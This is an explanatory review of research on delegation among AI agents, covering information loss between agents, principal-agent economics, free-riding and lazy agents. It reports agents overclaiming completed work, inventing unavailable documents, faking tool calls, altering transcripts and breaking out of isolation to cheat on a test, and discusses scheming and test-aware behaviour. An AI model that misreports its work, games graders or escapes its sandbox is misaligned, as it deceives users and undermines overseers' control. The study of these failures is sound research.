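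Agents find it harder to pass on something they are still working out. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 text games with hidden rules. Either a single agent played eight rounds of a game and kept its whole history, or eight agents played one round each and left the next player a note of at most 300 characters, which was enough space to state the rules in full. All six models did worse as a relay. After eight agents, the relay played about as well as a single agent did after four rounds, or after two and a half to three for two of the models.

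Liu then changed one part of the relay at a time. These are GPT-6.1 Sol's average scores, out of 5, in the last four rounds of the ten games where its relay lost most:

| What the next player has | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one round of play | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the record of every round | 3.47 |
| The record itself | 4.29 |
| The record and its own memory of playing every round | 4.24 |

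Replacing the agent did no harm as long as the new one could read the record. Most of the loss came from writing each note from the previous one. Choosing the ten worst games exaggerates the differences, since the relay was probably unlucky in some of them. Across all 56 games, writing from the full record regained 0.39 of the 0.64 points that the relay had lost. Instructing agents to revise the old note or keep a list of what they had confirmed made little difference.

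Some rules only become apparent after several rounds. A player who sees a lamp blink before the round ends doesn't know whether the blink matters and leaves it out of the note, so the next player can't connect it with a blink they see themselves. GPT-6.1 Sol kept a correct fact in its notes 89% of the time and added a missing one 14% of the time. At those rates, gains and losses would balance when the note contained about 56% of the facts, and the share levelled off at 50%. But Liu's players can recover missing facts because they collect new evidence every round. In a chain that only passes on instructions, keeping 89% of the facts at each handoff would leave 44% after seven handoffs.

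Real networks also branch, with many workers reporting to a few coordinators. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) models an agent that receives $b$ findings and passes on each with probability $Cb^{-\delta}$, so agents with more to summarise keep a smaller share. If $N$ findings go up through $k$ equal levels, the expected number that reach the top is $C^k N^{1-\delta}$. The study estimates $\delta$ at 0.34 from 600 research sessions in real use. If $C$ were 0.9, one agent summarising 64 findings would keep about 14, while three levels of agents, each combining four inputs, would keep about 11. The extra levels lose more findings, but the top agent reads only four inputs instead of 64.

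### What goes wrong in recorded teams

Research on how real agent teams fail often starts from MAST, a classification of failures (Cemri et al., 2025). It is based on 1,642 annotated runs from seven software frameworks and groups 14 kinds of failure under system design, misalignment between agents, and weak verification. In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) attribute most of the failures to poor specification and coordination rather than weak models.

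MAST's labels don't always identify the cause of a failure. Ishfaq and Melo examined 242 runs labeled as misalignment between agents and found 39 in which one agent clearly misjudged what another knew or intended. They had already set aside 258 other runs in which the supposed partner only executed code. Their criteria were strict because they wanted to turn the cases into test questions, but many of these "misalignments" were evidently problems with tools or protocols. The runs also come from models of the GPT-4o generation.

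Splitting a problem that one agent can solve between two agents is a more controlled way to measure what is lost in communication. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave each of two copies of a model half the information. It defines the tax as the score of one agent with all the information minus the score of the pair. On 32 tasks, the weakest of 11 models lost about half of their solo success, and the loss shrank steadily as models got stronger. The loss was largest on spatial tasks, partly because two agents can describe the same grid from different corners.

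Pairs of agents that failed tended to make four mistakes. They made claims that neither agent's information supported, didn't ask each other for missing facts, didn't combine the facts they had, and accepted answers without working them out again. A prompt warning against these mistakes recovered a substantial part of the loss, so the agents could do better than they did by default. The strongest models tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are about a year old. Larger groups may also fail to discuss facts that only one member has.

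Newer models still have some of these habits when the agents belong to different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs with models including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and identified 20 kinds of failure. Each agent had private documents and tools, and a directory of the other agents. Agents often changed constraints such as price ceilings and approval requirements when they delegated work. They seldom contacted a colleague unless the task's wording pointed them to one. In one antitrust case, the lead agent reported that nobody had provided an expert's report. Another agent in the directory had the report, but the lead had never asked for it.

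No agent in these runs went back to a source to check a colleague's factual claim. Designers therefore have to build in the check that raises survival from 60% to 90%, because they can't assume agents will do it unprompted. The scenarios were meant to expose failures, so the study is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

### Conflicts that vanish before they reach the lead

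Each report that agents send back up a chain can be accurate, yet together the reports can still leave out what matters. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency*, planted 73 numerical conflicts in the documents for 11 due-diligence reviews. In these reviews, an agent looks for warning signs before a business deal. For example, two documents might give different revenues for the same company and year. Three inexpensive models did each review twice under each of three rules, with similar budgets. When the rule required delegation, only workers could read the documents.

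| Rule | Agents read both figures | Lead received both | Report flagged the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation | 50.2% | 50.2% | 16.2% |
| Delegation optional | 62.8% | 54.8% | 24.2% |
| Delegation required | 68.7% | 24.4% | 13.2% |

Teams required to delegate found the most evidence but flagged the fewest conflicts. A worker who sees only one of two conflicting revenue figures has no reason to suspect it and may leave it out of the summary. When a single worker read both figures, teams flagged 34% of conflicts, compared with 23% for the lone agent on the same cases. When different workers read them, teams flagged 10% and the lone agent 19%. How the lead divides the documents therefore matters a great deal, but the lead has to divide them before anyone knows where the conflicts are.

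The two GPT models did better when delegation was optional than when it was banned, but their workers' reports can't explain much of the improvement. The models delegated in fewer than half of their runs, and their workers reported both figures in only one of 146 cases per model. Claude Haiku 5.5 did use its workers, and its detection rate rose from 16% to 30%. Zhang and colleagues give no margins of error, and with 11 reviews and two runs per model, the smaller differences could easily be chance.

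A larger experiment also found that delegation increased coverage. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) compares 600 reviews in which agents had to use subagents with 600 in which they could not. Subagents raised the average share of files that the team opened from 87% to 97%, and the average share of the text it read from 67% to 87%. But when a review was still incomplete, the final report tended to mislead readers about how much the agents had covered.

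### Authority, accountability and verification

Tomašev and colleagues base their proposals for delegation partly on research into human organisations, including the concept of a zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking about them. If every agent in a chain complies with anything that isn't clearly forbidden, a small misunderstanding can be passed down the chain. They therefore want agents to recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or refer to a human. They also want the limits on an agent's authority to depend on the task. The limits would be tighter when mistakes are hard to undo, as in deleting a database, and less trust would be needed when the result is easy to check.

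Their paper offers a framework without experiments, but other studies have tested parts of it. The approval experiment by Sun and colleagues supports making authority explicit in each handoff. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) tests ways of enforcing authority while agents delegate. Without rules, violations rose from none to 21% as the researchers made the permitted route less attractive. A prompt setting out the rules prevented all violations in 384 runs, which was better than a program that checked requests using only local information and allowed 22 violations. A program that used provenance, the record of where something came from, allowed none.

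Heng found a case where showing agents their running total did not reliably keep them within a limit. A planner, an executor and a verifier shared a limit of 20 command runs, which no agent was responsible for enforcing. They exceeded it in all five trials without the running total and in four of five with it, though five trials per condition is very few. When the harness kept the count and blocked the 21st command, there were no violations, as its design guaranteed.

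These experiments don't test accountability in the sense of someone having to answer for the outcome. They also don't show whether agents can learn to question ambiguous requests without interrupting their principals over clear ones.

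## Do agents serve the interests of whoever delegates to them?

Agents can lose instructions even when they are all doing their best. Delegation can also fail when the party doing the work has its own aims and the party that wants the work done can't see everything. Economists call this the principal-agent problem, and their "agents" include employees, contractors and company managers.

Suppose the rowing club's orchestrator asks a testing agent to try the new booking page on 40 models of phone. The tester might try five and report that the page works on all 40. This is hidden action, or moral hazard, where the principal can't observe what the agent does after delegating the job. Or the orchestrator might have to choose between two testers, one of which can't imitate older phones and doesn't mention it. This is hidden information, or adverse selection, where the agent knows something about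 itself that the principal would want to know before choosing it. Neither would matter if the testers wanted exactly what the club's secretary wants, because they would then do the work properly or admit that they couldn't.

### Paying for effort that nobody can see

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analysed hidden action with a model that economists still use. The agent chooses an effort level $a$, which together with luck $\theta$ determines the outcome $x(a, \theta)$. The principal sees only the outcome, so payment can depend only on $x$. The principal therefore looks for a payment rule that the agent will accept and that makes the effort the principal wants the best choice for the agent too.

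For example, suppose effort costs a worker 1 and raises the chance of success from 0.6 to 0.9. The principal pays $w$ for success and nothing for failure. The worker makes the effort only if

$$0.9w - 1 \ge 0.6w, \quad \text{so} \quad w \ge \frac{1}{0.3} \approx 3.33.$$

The job then succeeds 90% of the time, so the principal pays 3.0 on average for effort that costs the worker 1. The payment has to be this high because a worker who makes no effort still succeeds, and gets paid, 60% of the time. If success is worth 8 to the principal, the effort adds 2.4 on average, which is more than it costs the worker but less than the principal would have to pay. The principal therefore does better to pay nothing and accept careless work.

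Holmstrom proved that in his model any extra information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can improve the contract. Suppose inspecting the log catches half of the workers who made no effort and never wrongly accuses anyone. If the principal pays only for success with a clean log, a lazy worker's chance of payment falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The payment needed to induce effort falls to 1/0.6, or about 1.67, and the principal's average cost falls to 1.5.

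A second layer of delegation has the opposite effect. Suppose the principal pays an orchestrator $W$ for success and can't see what the orchestrator pays the worker. The orchestrator collects $W$ 60% of the time if it pays the worker nothing, and 90% of the time if it pays the worker 3.33 for success, which costs it 3.0 on average. It is willing to pay the worker only if $0.9W - 3 \ge 0.6W$, so $W$ must be at least 10, which costs the principal 9.0 on average. The worker gets 3 of this and the orchestrator keeps 6, although it does no work in this example. Another layer would triple the principal's cost again.

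| What the principal can see | Average payment | Least that success must be worth to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker's effort | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| The outcome and an imperfect log | 1.5 | 5 |
| The outcome only | 3.0 | 10 |
| The outcome only, with an orchestrator in between | 9.0 | 30 |

These figures assume that nobody can charge the worker or the orchestrator for failure. If the worker could pay 2 in advance for the chance to do the job, that would make up the principal's whole loss. In Holmstrom's own model, the loss arises because the agent dislikes risk, and payment by results makes its income depend on luck. In his example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. Under the best available contract, the repairman makes half the effort he would if the owner could observe him.

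### Supervisors and tasks that are hard to measure

The principal could also hire somebody to watch the worker. Tirole's working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985) showed how this can fail. A worker makes parts, and an engineer inspects a sample and reports how many are faulty, because the principal can't judge the quality. If the engineer earns a fixed wage, she has no reason to lie, and the principal can base the worker's pay on her report. But if the worker can secretly do favours for her in return for hiding faults, both can gain. In this extreme case, the principal gains nothing by employing her.

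Tirole notes that the favours are usually something other than money and that long relationships make them easier to arrange, which he thinks helps explain why organisations use outside consultants and move officials around. As a remedy, he proposes making the supervisor's pay depend partly on an outcome that reflects true quality, such as customer complaints. Among software agents, supervision can fail without an exchange of favours. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (2026) describes an orchestrator that let a subagent labelled as belonging to the orchestrator's own model family install software and never asked for an independent check.

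Even an honest supervisor can report only what she can measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, considered agents who divide their attention among several tasks. Their main example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Teachers might work harder, but they might also spend less time encouraging curiosity and teaching creative thinking and writing, which the tests don't measure. One teacher in South Carolina passed the test answers to her pupils. The harder one task is to measure, the weaker the case for rewarding another task that competes with it for attention, and sometimes a fixed wage is best.

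The same reasoning applies to a coding agent whose orchestrator judges it only by whether the tests pass. Putting more weight on the tests could produce code that passes them but nobody can maintain. Besides adjusting pay, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the principal can restrict what the agent is allowed to do, or give easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. They also point out that if principal and agent share an objective, the ideal result needs no performance pay. This matters for AI because developers can try to train a model to share its principal's objective, whereas employers mostly have to take their employees' aims as they are.

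### Does the analogy hold for language models?

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that principal-agent theory applies to networks of AI agents because they have both conditions the theory assumes, unequal information and conflicting goals. The case for unequal information is strong. A subagent reads material that the orchestrator can't also read without losing much of the benefit of delegating, nobody can reliably determine a model's aims by inspecting its internals, and the reasoning a model shows may differ from what led to its answer.

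Rauba and colleagues base their case for conflicting goals on research into scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims its principal doesn't share. They treat an agent that conceals its current actions as a case of hidden action, and one that conceals its character until people trust it with more freedom as a case of hidden information. But much of their evidence comes from simulations in which researchers created a conflict, for example by threatening a model with replacement. A subagent testing a booking page faces no such threat, so these experiments don't establish that ordinary delegation involves conflicting goals. Tomašev and colleagues say most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though a badly specified reward in training can cause similar trouble. They expect hidden agendas to become more common as agents act for different people and organisations.

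The economic model also depends on wages, and language models don't receive any. An orchestrator can promise a subagent a bonus, but the promise is only more text in the subagent's prompt. Like other wording, it might change the subagent's behaviour, but the calculation that gave 3.33 can't predict how. A subagent has no other job to take, so the principal doesn't have to offer enough to keep it.

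The closest thing to a wage is the score a grader gives a model's attempts in training, which the developer uses to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Effort corresponds to the text the model generates and the tools it uses. Limits on its budget or penalties for long answers can discourage thorough work during training, whether or not the model finds work unpleasant. Monitoring corresponds to whatever the grader checks.

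Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a claim of complete work, 0 if it catches the claim being false, and 0.4 for an honest report of partial work. If it catches fewer than 60% of false claims, a false claim scores higher on average than an honest report. Training would then encourage false claims, even without any intent to deceive. An orchestrator gives the model a job only after this training, so it can't undo the effect by offering better terms. The theory therefore fits a developer training a model better than it fits an orchestrator instructing a subagent.

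Rauba and colleagues respond to the objection that agents may not be rational by arguing that models are trained to optimise an objective, so treating them as maximisers is often more natural than it is for people. But training on a score produces behaviour that scored well in training. The model need not pursue the score, or any other fixed aim, in new situations. Rauba and colleagues also concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract with a language model, and suggest that releasing the model to the public could count as one.

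Some differences from human employment help the principal. A developer can test copies of a model thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and an orchestrator can often read a worker's full log or run the same job again. Tomašev and colleagues note that frontier models can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently, which makes testing less informative. It can also be unclear whose interests a subagent should serve. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* that developers train most models as if they had a single principal, but a subagent has both an orchestrator and the user that the orchestrator serves.

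### What agents report about their own work

Most of the evidence on misreporting comes from single agents that report to a person. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks in which the agent couldn't open a file, the file didn't contain the answer, or a document it was supposed to download didn't exist. Agents that couldn't open the file failed to report this in 27.5% (GPT-4.1) to 97.5% (Kimi K2) of cases. When a readable file with a similar name was in the same folder, GLM-4.5 used that file without saying so 90% of the time. Some agents invented the document they couldn't download, saved it, and then analysed it.

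Guo and colleagues call this deception, but their definition requires only that the final report makes the job look more successful than the log shows. They also found that agents did this more often when they had to answer in a strict format. An agent that must choose A, B, C or D has no obvious place to mention a broken tool, so in some of these cases the agent may just have been following a badly designed format.

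*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* tests newer models on file reviews that they could have completed. Agents from 12 models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 reviews. They claimed that the review was complete in 52.8% of these cases and didn't mention the gap in another 27.5%. Claude Sonnet 5 once opened one of 240 mathematical proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. When asked what its review of a program had covered, GPT-5.6 Terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true but hid the fact that it had never opened 85 of them.

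Reviews that falsely claimed to be complete missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for reviews in which the agent opened every file. But the study used only five kinds of review, which the researchers adjusted, mainly using Claude Opus, until agents overclaimed. The percentages therefore don't estimate how often agents overclaim in ordinary work.

In the same study, teams with subagents covered more of the files and reported 69.6% of the planted defects, compared with 49.9% for agents working alone. But when a review was still incomplete, the Claude models were more likely to mislead the user if they had delegated, and the GPT models misled the user almost every time, with or without subagents.

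These figures cover only what the lead agent told the user, so they don't show whether a subagent misled the lead or the lead left out a subagent's honest warning. A lead can also pass on a false claim in good faith. In documentation quoted by the study, Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

*Lost in Delegation* (2026) examines what workers tell an orchestrator in systems that search the web. In one case, the orchestrator asked for economic growth figures from the World Bank's website. The worker couldn't open the page because the site blocks automated visitors, but it didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending similar requests that failed for the same reason. The worker gained nothing by its silence, and the information may simply have been lost in the handoff. The orchestrator can also be too suspicious. When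 a worker correctly reported that a novel came out in 2016, the orchestrator rejected that date and settled on 2022.

There is good evidence that agents misreport their work to people, but much less on how often subagents misreport to the orchestrators that direct them. The same models are used in both cases, so subagents probably misreport to orchestrators too, but an orchestrator's instructions differ from a person's and could make misreporting more or less common.

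### Trying to get honest reports

Asking agents to be honest has helped only a little. Guo and colleagues found that adding instructions to the prompt led to limited reductions in misreporting, and *Lost in Delegation* reports limited gains from telling workers to report failed searches.

Changing an agent's incentives means changing its training. OpenAI attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure, which OpenAI says reduced the problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, the later GPT-5.6 models still misled the user in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because nobody has tested the same models without it. But a model could learn to admit that a task is impossible without learning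 to admit that it stopped early on a task that was merely long.

Inspection is more promising, because software can check some claims without judging an agent's honesty. The researchers found the false claims by using the tool logs to count the files whose contents had reached an agent. A harness could attach the same count to every subagent's report. The count would be an imperfect signal of the kind Holmstrom showed to be valuable, and producing it would take very few resources.

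Holmstrom and Milgrom's warning would still apply if the orchestrator judged its workers by the count. The researchers counted a file as opened if an agent had seen one line that appeared nowhere else. Of the reviews that passed this test for every file, 17.8% had covered less than half of the text. A worker could therefore earn a perfect count by reading only a small part of each file.

Agents may also tamper with the record of what they did. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be running in isolation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The evaluation organisation METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. Some of the agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and had tested ways to alter them. A log is good evidence only if the software running the agent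 writes it and the agent can't edit it.

The overclaiming study didn't test whether review by a second agent would make reports more honest, but one of its results is a reason for caution. In some runs, a model given a single faulty proof to approve restated the faulty step in its correct form, didn't note the change, and certified that it had checked every line. A reviewer that does this will approve the error even when it has the right file and no reason to side with the author.

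A reviewer can check a report more easily against a record of what the agent did. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 classify the incomplete reviews, giving it each report and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. Without the list, a reviewer could not have told from the report that Sonnet 5 had opened one proof rather than 240. When the researchers repeated each classification eight times, a single verdict matched the majority 97.7% of the time, so the verdicts were consistent, though not necessarily correct.

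## Do agents free-ride on one another's work?

Free-riding means benefiting from a joint effort while leaving the work to others. An agent that skips part of its job lets down whoever assigned it, and if several agents share the job, its teammates may also have to do the missing part. Suppose four agents maintain a rowing club's website, and each can spend its budget on its own features or on tests that protect everyone's code. Each would do best by building its own features while the other three wrote the tests.

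Economists study this problem with the public goods game. Each of $N$ players starts with $e$ units and chooses how many to contribute to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by $\alpha$ and shares it equally, so a player who contributes $c_i$ ends with

$$\pi_i = (e - c_i) + \frac{\alpha \sum_{j} c_j}{N}.$$

With four players, 20 units each and a multiplier of 1.6, the results are as follows if everyone contributes all or nothing.

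| Number who contribute | Each contributor ends with | Each holdout ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | – |
| 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 2 | 16 | 36 |
| 1 | 8 | 28 |
| 0 | – | 20 |

Each unit contributed creates 1.6 units but returns only 0.4 to the player who gave it. A player who keeps all 20 units instead of contributing them therefore gains 12, whatever the others do. If all four do this, each ends with 20 units instead of 32.

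### Why a better split doesn't solve it

Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, showed that dividing the proceeds differently can't make all the players work efficiently if the team shares out its whole product and nobody can observe individual effort. Border's lecture notes, *Moral hazard in teams*, call the first condition budget balance, meaning that the members' shares must always add up to exactly what the team produces.

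This follows from the game's payoffs. We can treat each contribution as effort that takes 20 from a worker and adds 32 to the team's output. If all four work, they produce 128, and if one stops, they produce 96. A worker will keep working only if stopping would reduce its share by at least the 20 it saves. Since nobody can tell who stopped, all four shares would have to fall by at least 20 each, or 80 in total. But output falls by only 32, so the shares can't fall by more than 32 in total.

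An outsider can solve the problem by taking what the workers don't receive. Suppose she pays each worker 32 if output reaches 128 and nothing otherwise. A worker who stops while the others work loses 32 and saves only 20. But a worker who expects a colleague to stop has no reason to work, so the whole team may still do nothing. The outsider would also keep 96 if exactly one worker stopped, so she shouldn't be able to interfere with the work. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, showed that Holmstrom's remedy doesn't generally produce efficient effort if the workers dislike risk. Such workers can sometimes solve the problem without an outsider by using a "massacre" contract, which punishes all but one of them when output is low.

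A developer training AI agents doesn't face the same limit, because the team's full score, unlike a sum of money, can be given to every agent. No agent then has to share the benefit of its own effort. If trained agents still leave the work to a partner, the reason must be something other than the one Holmstrom identified.

### Early tests with a shared resource

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a related problem, in which agents take from a common stock instead of contributing to one. In one version of its simulation, GovSim, five agents fish a lake that holds 100 tons. Each month they privately choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the lake's limit. If each agent takes ten tons a month, the lake stays full, but if the stock falls below five tons, it never recovers.

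GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, but it kept the resource going for 12 months in only 8 of 15 runs. Many smaller models used it up in the first month. Those agents earned only about 20 units each, when careful fishing would have earned them 120, so a selfish agent that planned ahead would have left more fish. Piatti and colleagues attribute most of the failures to poor foresight, and found that survival improved when they prompted agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. Free-riding mattered more in a separate test, where adding a newcomer told to maximise its own profit reduced the survival rate from 53% to 33%.

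Newer models don't always do better. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar game in which one agent, the king, has more power than the rest. GPT-4o lasted all 12 rounds, while o3 averaged 7.2, GPT-5 3.8 and o4-mini 1.2. The study attributes these three models' failures to short-term thinking and to assuming the worst about the king. An agent that takes fish because it expects the king to take them anyway has a different problem from one that hopes others will show restraint.

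### Do reasoning models free-ride more?

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per round and a multiplier of 1.6. The agents couldn't talk, and their instructions didn't give them a goal. Each round, they first chose between a group whose members could reward or punish each other and a group without sanctions. The researchers counted an agent as free-riding in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer.

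The four conventional models tested, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, never free-rode. OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did so 69% of the time. In one round it wrote that "contributing 0 tokens allows me to maximize my own payoff".

The evidence that reasoning causes free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. All the reasoning models came from OpenAI, and o1-preview and o3-mini on its high setting, two of those that often free-rode, had only one run each. On its medium setting, o3-mini never free-rode, though it contributed only about half its tokens. However, o1-mini and Llama behaved much the same under different game settings and with a different prompt.

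*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on four games that set individual gain against the common good, including a three-player public goods game. When the agents played once, with no means of enforcing cooperation, all the modern models, reasoning or not, nearly always chose the selfish action. Even GPT-4o free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game.

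GPT-4o never free-rode in the earlier study, but its instructions there were different. Tewolde and colleagues told every agent to maximise its own points, and in a single round of these games the selfish action earns an agent the most points. Their result therefore shows that the models can identify that action and follow the instruction, but not that they would be selfish without being told to maximise their own points. It is relevant to networks in which a designer tells each agent to maximise its own score.

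Research on people doesn't predict how models will behave either. People usually contribute less as the rounds go on, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that only one of 11 models did the same. Seven contributed more at the end of the game than at the start, and three contributed the same amount.

### Sanctions, contracts and mediators

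People often sustain cooperation by punishing free-riders, even when it leaves them worse off. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' sanctioning groups, an agent could spend one token either to take three from another agent or to give it one. Human players in an earlier version of the game punished 1.66 times as often as they rewarded, but every model's agents rewarded more often than they punished. Llama's agents still contributed 18.7 tokens on average, slightly more than the humans' 18.3, so punishment isn't always necessary. GPT-4o's agents contributed five tokens fewer than Llama's but earned more, probably because they wasted nothing on punishment.

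Other experiments suggest that punishment can make matters worse. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies*, contributions fell furthest among the models that spent the most on punishment and didn't change in the two models that never punished. This is a correlation across 11 models, and falling contributions may have provoked the punishment. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) provides more direct evidence by comparing games with and without punishment. The option to punish slightly lowered contributions among small models, whereas it raises people's final contributions by about 12 tokens. Three of the models tended to punish the agents that had contributed most.

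A contract can remove the temptation to free-ride if the players agree on payments in advance. In the four-player game above, suppose every holdout must pay each of the other three players five units. A lone holdout then ends with 29 instead of 44, which is less than the 32 it would get by contributing. Contributing is the better choice whatever the others do, because the fine of 15 exceeds the 12 a player gains by holding out.

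A mediator is a third party that chooses for any player who delegates to it. It could announce that it will contribute for all four players if they all delegate, and contribute nothing otherwise. If the others delegate, a player gets 32 by delegating too and 20 by refusing. But a single refusal is enough to prevent anyone from cooperating.

In *CoopEval*, the agents proposed and voted on the contracts and mediators themselves. This table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation they achieved, where 0% means everyone was selfish and 100% means everyone cooperated.

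| Mechanism | Public goods game | Average of four games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 7% |
| Seeing new partners' past actions | 10–17% | 23–32% |
| Playing repeatedly with the same partners | 33% | 59% |
| Mediator | 47% | 70% |
| Contract | 88% | 80% |

Contracts beat mediators mainly because GPT-4o and a small Qwen model often failed to delegate to the mediator. When Tewolde and colleagues simulated users switching to the models that earned most, contracts and mediators both achieved almost the whole gain. Without a mechanism, the same process eliminated what little cooperation there was. They didn't test punishment, so no experiment here compares contracts, mediators and punishment on the same models.

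A contract can raise the group's total without benefiting everyone. In the public goods game with contracts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1.0 each player gets when all are selfish, while the Qwen model averaged 1.78. The margins of error are wide, but Tewolde and colleagues also say that Claude was sometimes too generous. Such a result would be a failure for an agent that represents a customer, even if the group did well.

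These contracts also relied on software that tracked what each player did and enforced the payments. Holmstrom's problem arises because nobody can observe what each person did. A contract could require an agent to write tests, but somebody would still have to check whether the tests were good.

### How training can teach an agent to do nothing

Researchers noticed lazy agents before anyone trained teams of language models. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) explains how they can arise when two agents receive the same reward. Once one agent has learned something useful, the other may stop experimenting, because its experiments could disrupt its partner's work and lower their shared reward.

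In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in pairs of agents that answer mathematics questions. The first agent plans the solution and monitors progress, and the second carries out the steps. Both run on the same Qwen2.5 model, and an existing training method gives them a shared reward based on the final answer. After training, the second agent often sent back blank messages or repeated the plan.

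Zhang and colleagues measured each agent's contribution by preventing the model from attending to one message and recording how much this changed its predictions for the next one. By this measure, the second agent's contribution fell almost to zero during training. On one set of problems, the pair scored 75.0% before training and 74.4% after it. Telling the agents not to give trivial answers raised the score only to 75.6%.

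Zhang and colleagues trace the problem to the training formula, which divides the reward signal by the number of turns in the conversation. If a pair finds the right answer in two turns, each turn gets half the weight, but if it takes six, each gets only a sixth. A blank reply that leads to a two-turn solution therefore gets three times as much reinforcement as a useful reply in a six-turn one. They say the same bias favours short conversations when the answer is wrong, but their formula would penalise each turn of a short failure more strongly, so the explanation holds only for successful attempts.

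Their remedy removes the division, rewards messages that influence what follows, and trains the second agent to discard its earlier work and start again when necessary. With the 7-billion-parameter model, this raised the pair's average on seven mathematics tests from 52.0% to 58.4%, compared with 55.1% for a lone agent with ordinary training. On a set of olympiad problems, the new method scored 52.3%. Restoring the division lowered that score to 47.9%, and removing the reward for influence instead lowered it to 45.3%. These results come from small models that used no tools. Influence is also an imperfect measure of useful work, since a misleading message can change a partner's next step as much as a helpful one.

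Neither agent gained anything by leaving the work to the other, so this isn't free-riding in the economic sense. An older remedy, the difference reward, gives each agent the team's score minus an estimate of the team's score without that agent. An idle agent therefore gets nothing. The estimate can take a lot of computation.

A badly chosen reward can also produce idle agents. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes orchestrators that earn a bonus for parallel work by starting subagents that do nothing useful. The training method for Moonshot AI's Kimi model counters this by also rewarding finished subtasks.

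### Telling free-riding from its look-alikes

An agent may do nothing because it is waiting for another agent to start. The volunteer's dilemma is a simple model of this. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) uses a version in which each volunteer gets 0 and each other player gets 1, but everyone gets −5 if nobody volunteers. If all players use the same strategy and none can do better by changing it alone, nobody volunteers about 3% of the time in a group of two and 11% of the time in a group of five. A player who knew that nobody else would volunteer would do so, because 0 is better than −5, whereas in the public goods game a player does better by holding out even when nobody else will contribute.

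It is hard to tell whether an agent can't help or won't, since either can leave a teammate without the information it needs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) separates the two in a game where agents are told to cooperate and lose nothing by helping. The researchers automated the requests for information in one test and the replies in another. If a team does much better when software answers every request, for example, the agents' own replies were holding it back.

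In the tests, several highly capable models withheld information even though they understood the goal. Free-riding can't explain this, because withholding it saved them nothing. Giving these models a 10% share of the benefit made them cooperate. Models that were willing to cooperate but struggled to carry out the exchange needed an explicit procedure instead, which doubled their performance.

Together, these experiments suggest three ways to find out why a particular agent isn't doing its part. The table shows what to expect if there is only one cause.

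| Test | Free-riding | Waiting | Inability | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give it the whole job, alone | Does it | Does it | Fails | May decline |
| Tell it that no teammate will do its part | Still holds back | Does it | Fails | Declines |
| Make its part cost it nothing | Has no reason to hold back | May still wait | Fails | Declines |

Researchers should also check whether the agent gained by doing less. Some agents in the shared-computing test by Paliskara and colleagues left the budget idle, but in doing so they gave up their own users' jobs, which a free-rider wouldn't do.

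A team's output per member can also fall without anyone holding back. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that it falls faster in debates between models than in human groups, and links this to how often the agents give the same answers. The paper takes its name from research on human groups but explicitly doesn't claim that the agents are loafing. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) uses the word "loafing", but it examines how a model responds to the suggestion of peers, without any live exchange between agents. This could reveal deference to other opinions, but it can't show that an agent left work for a teammate.

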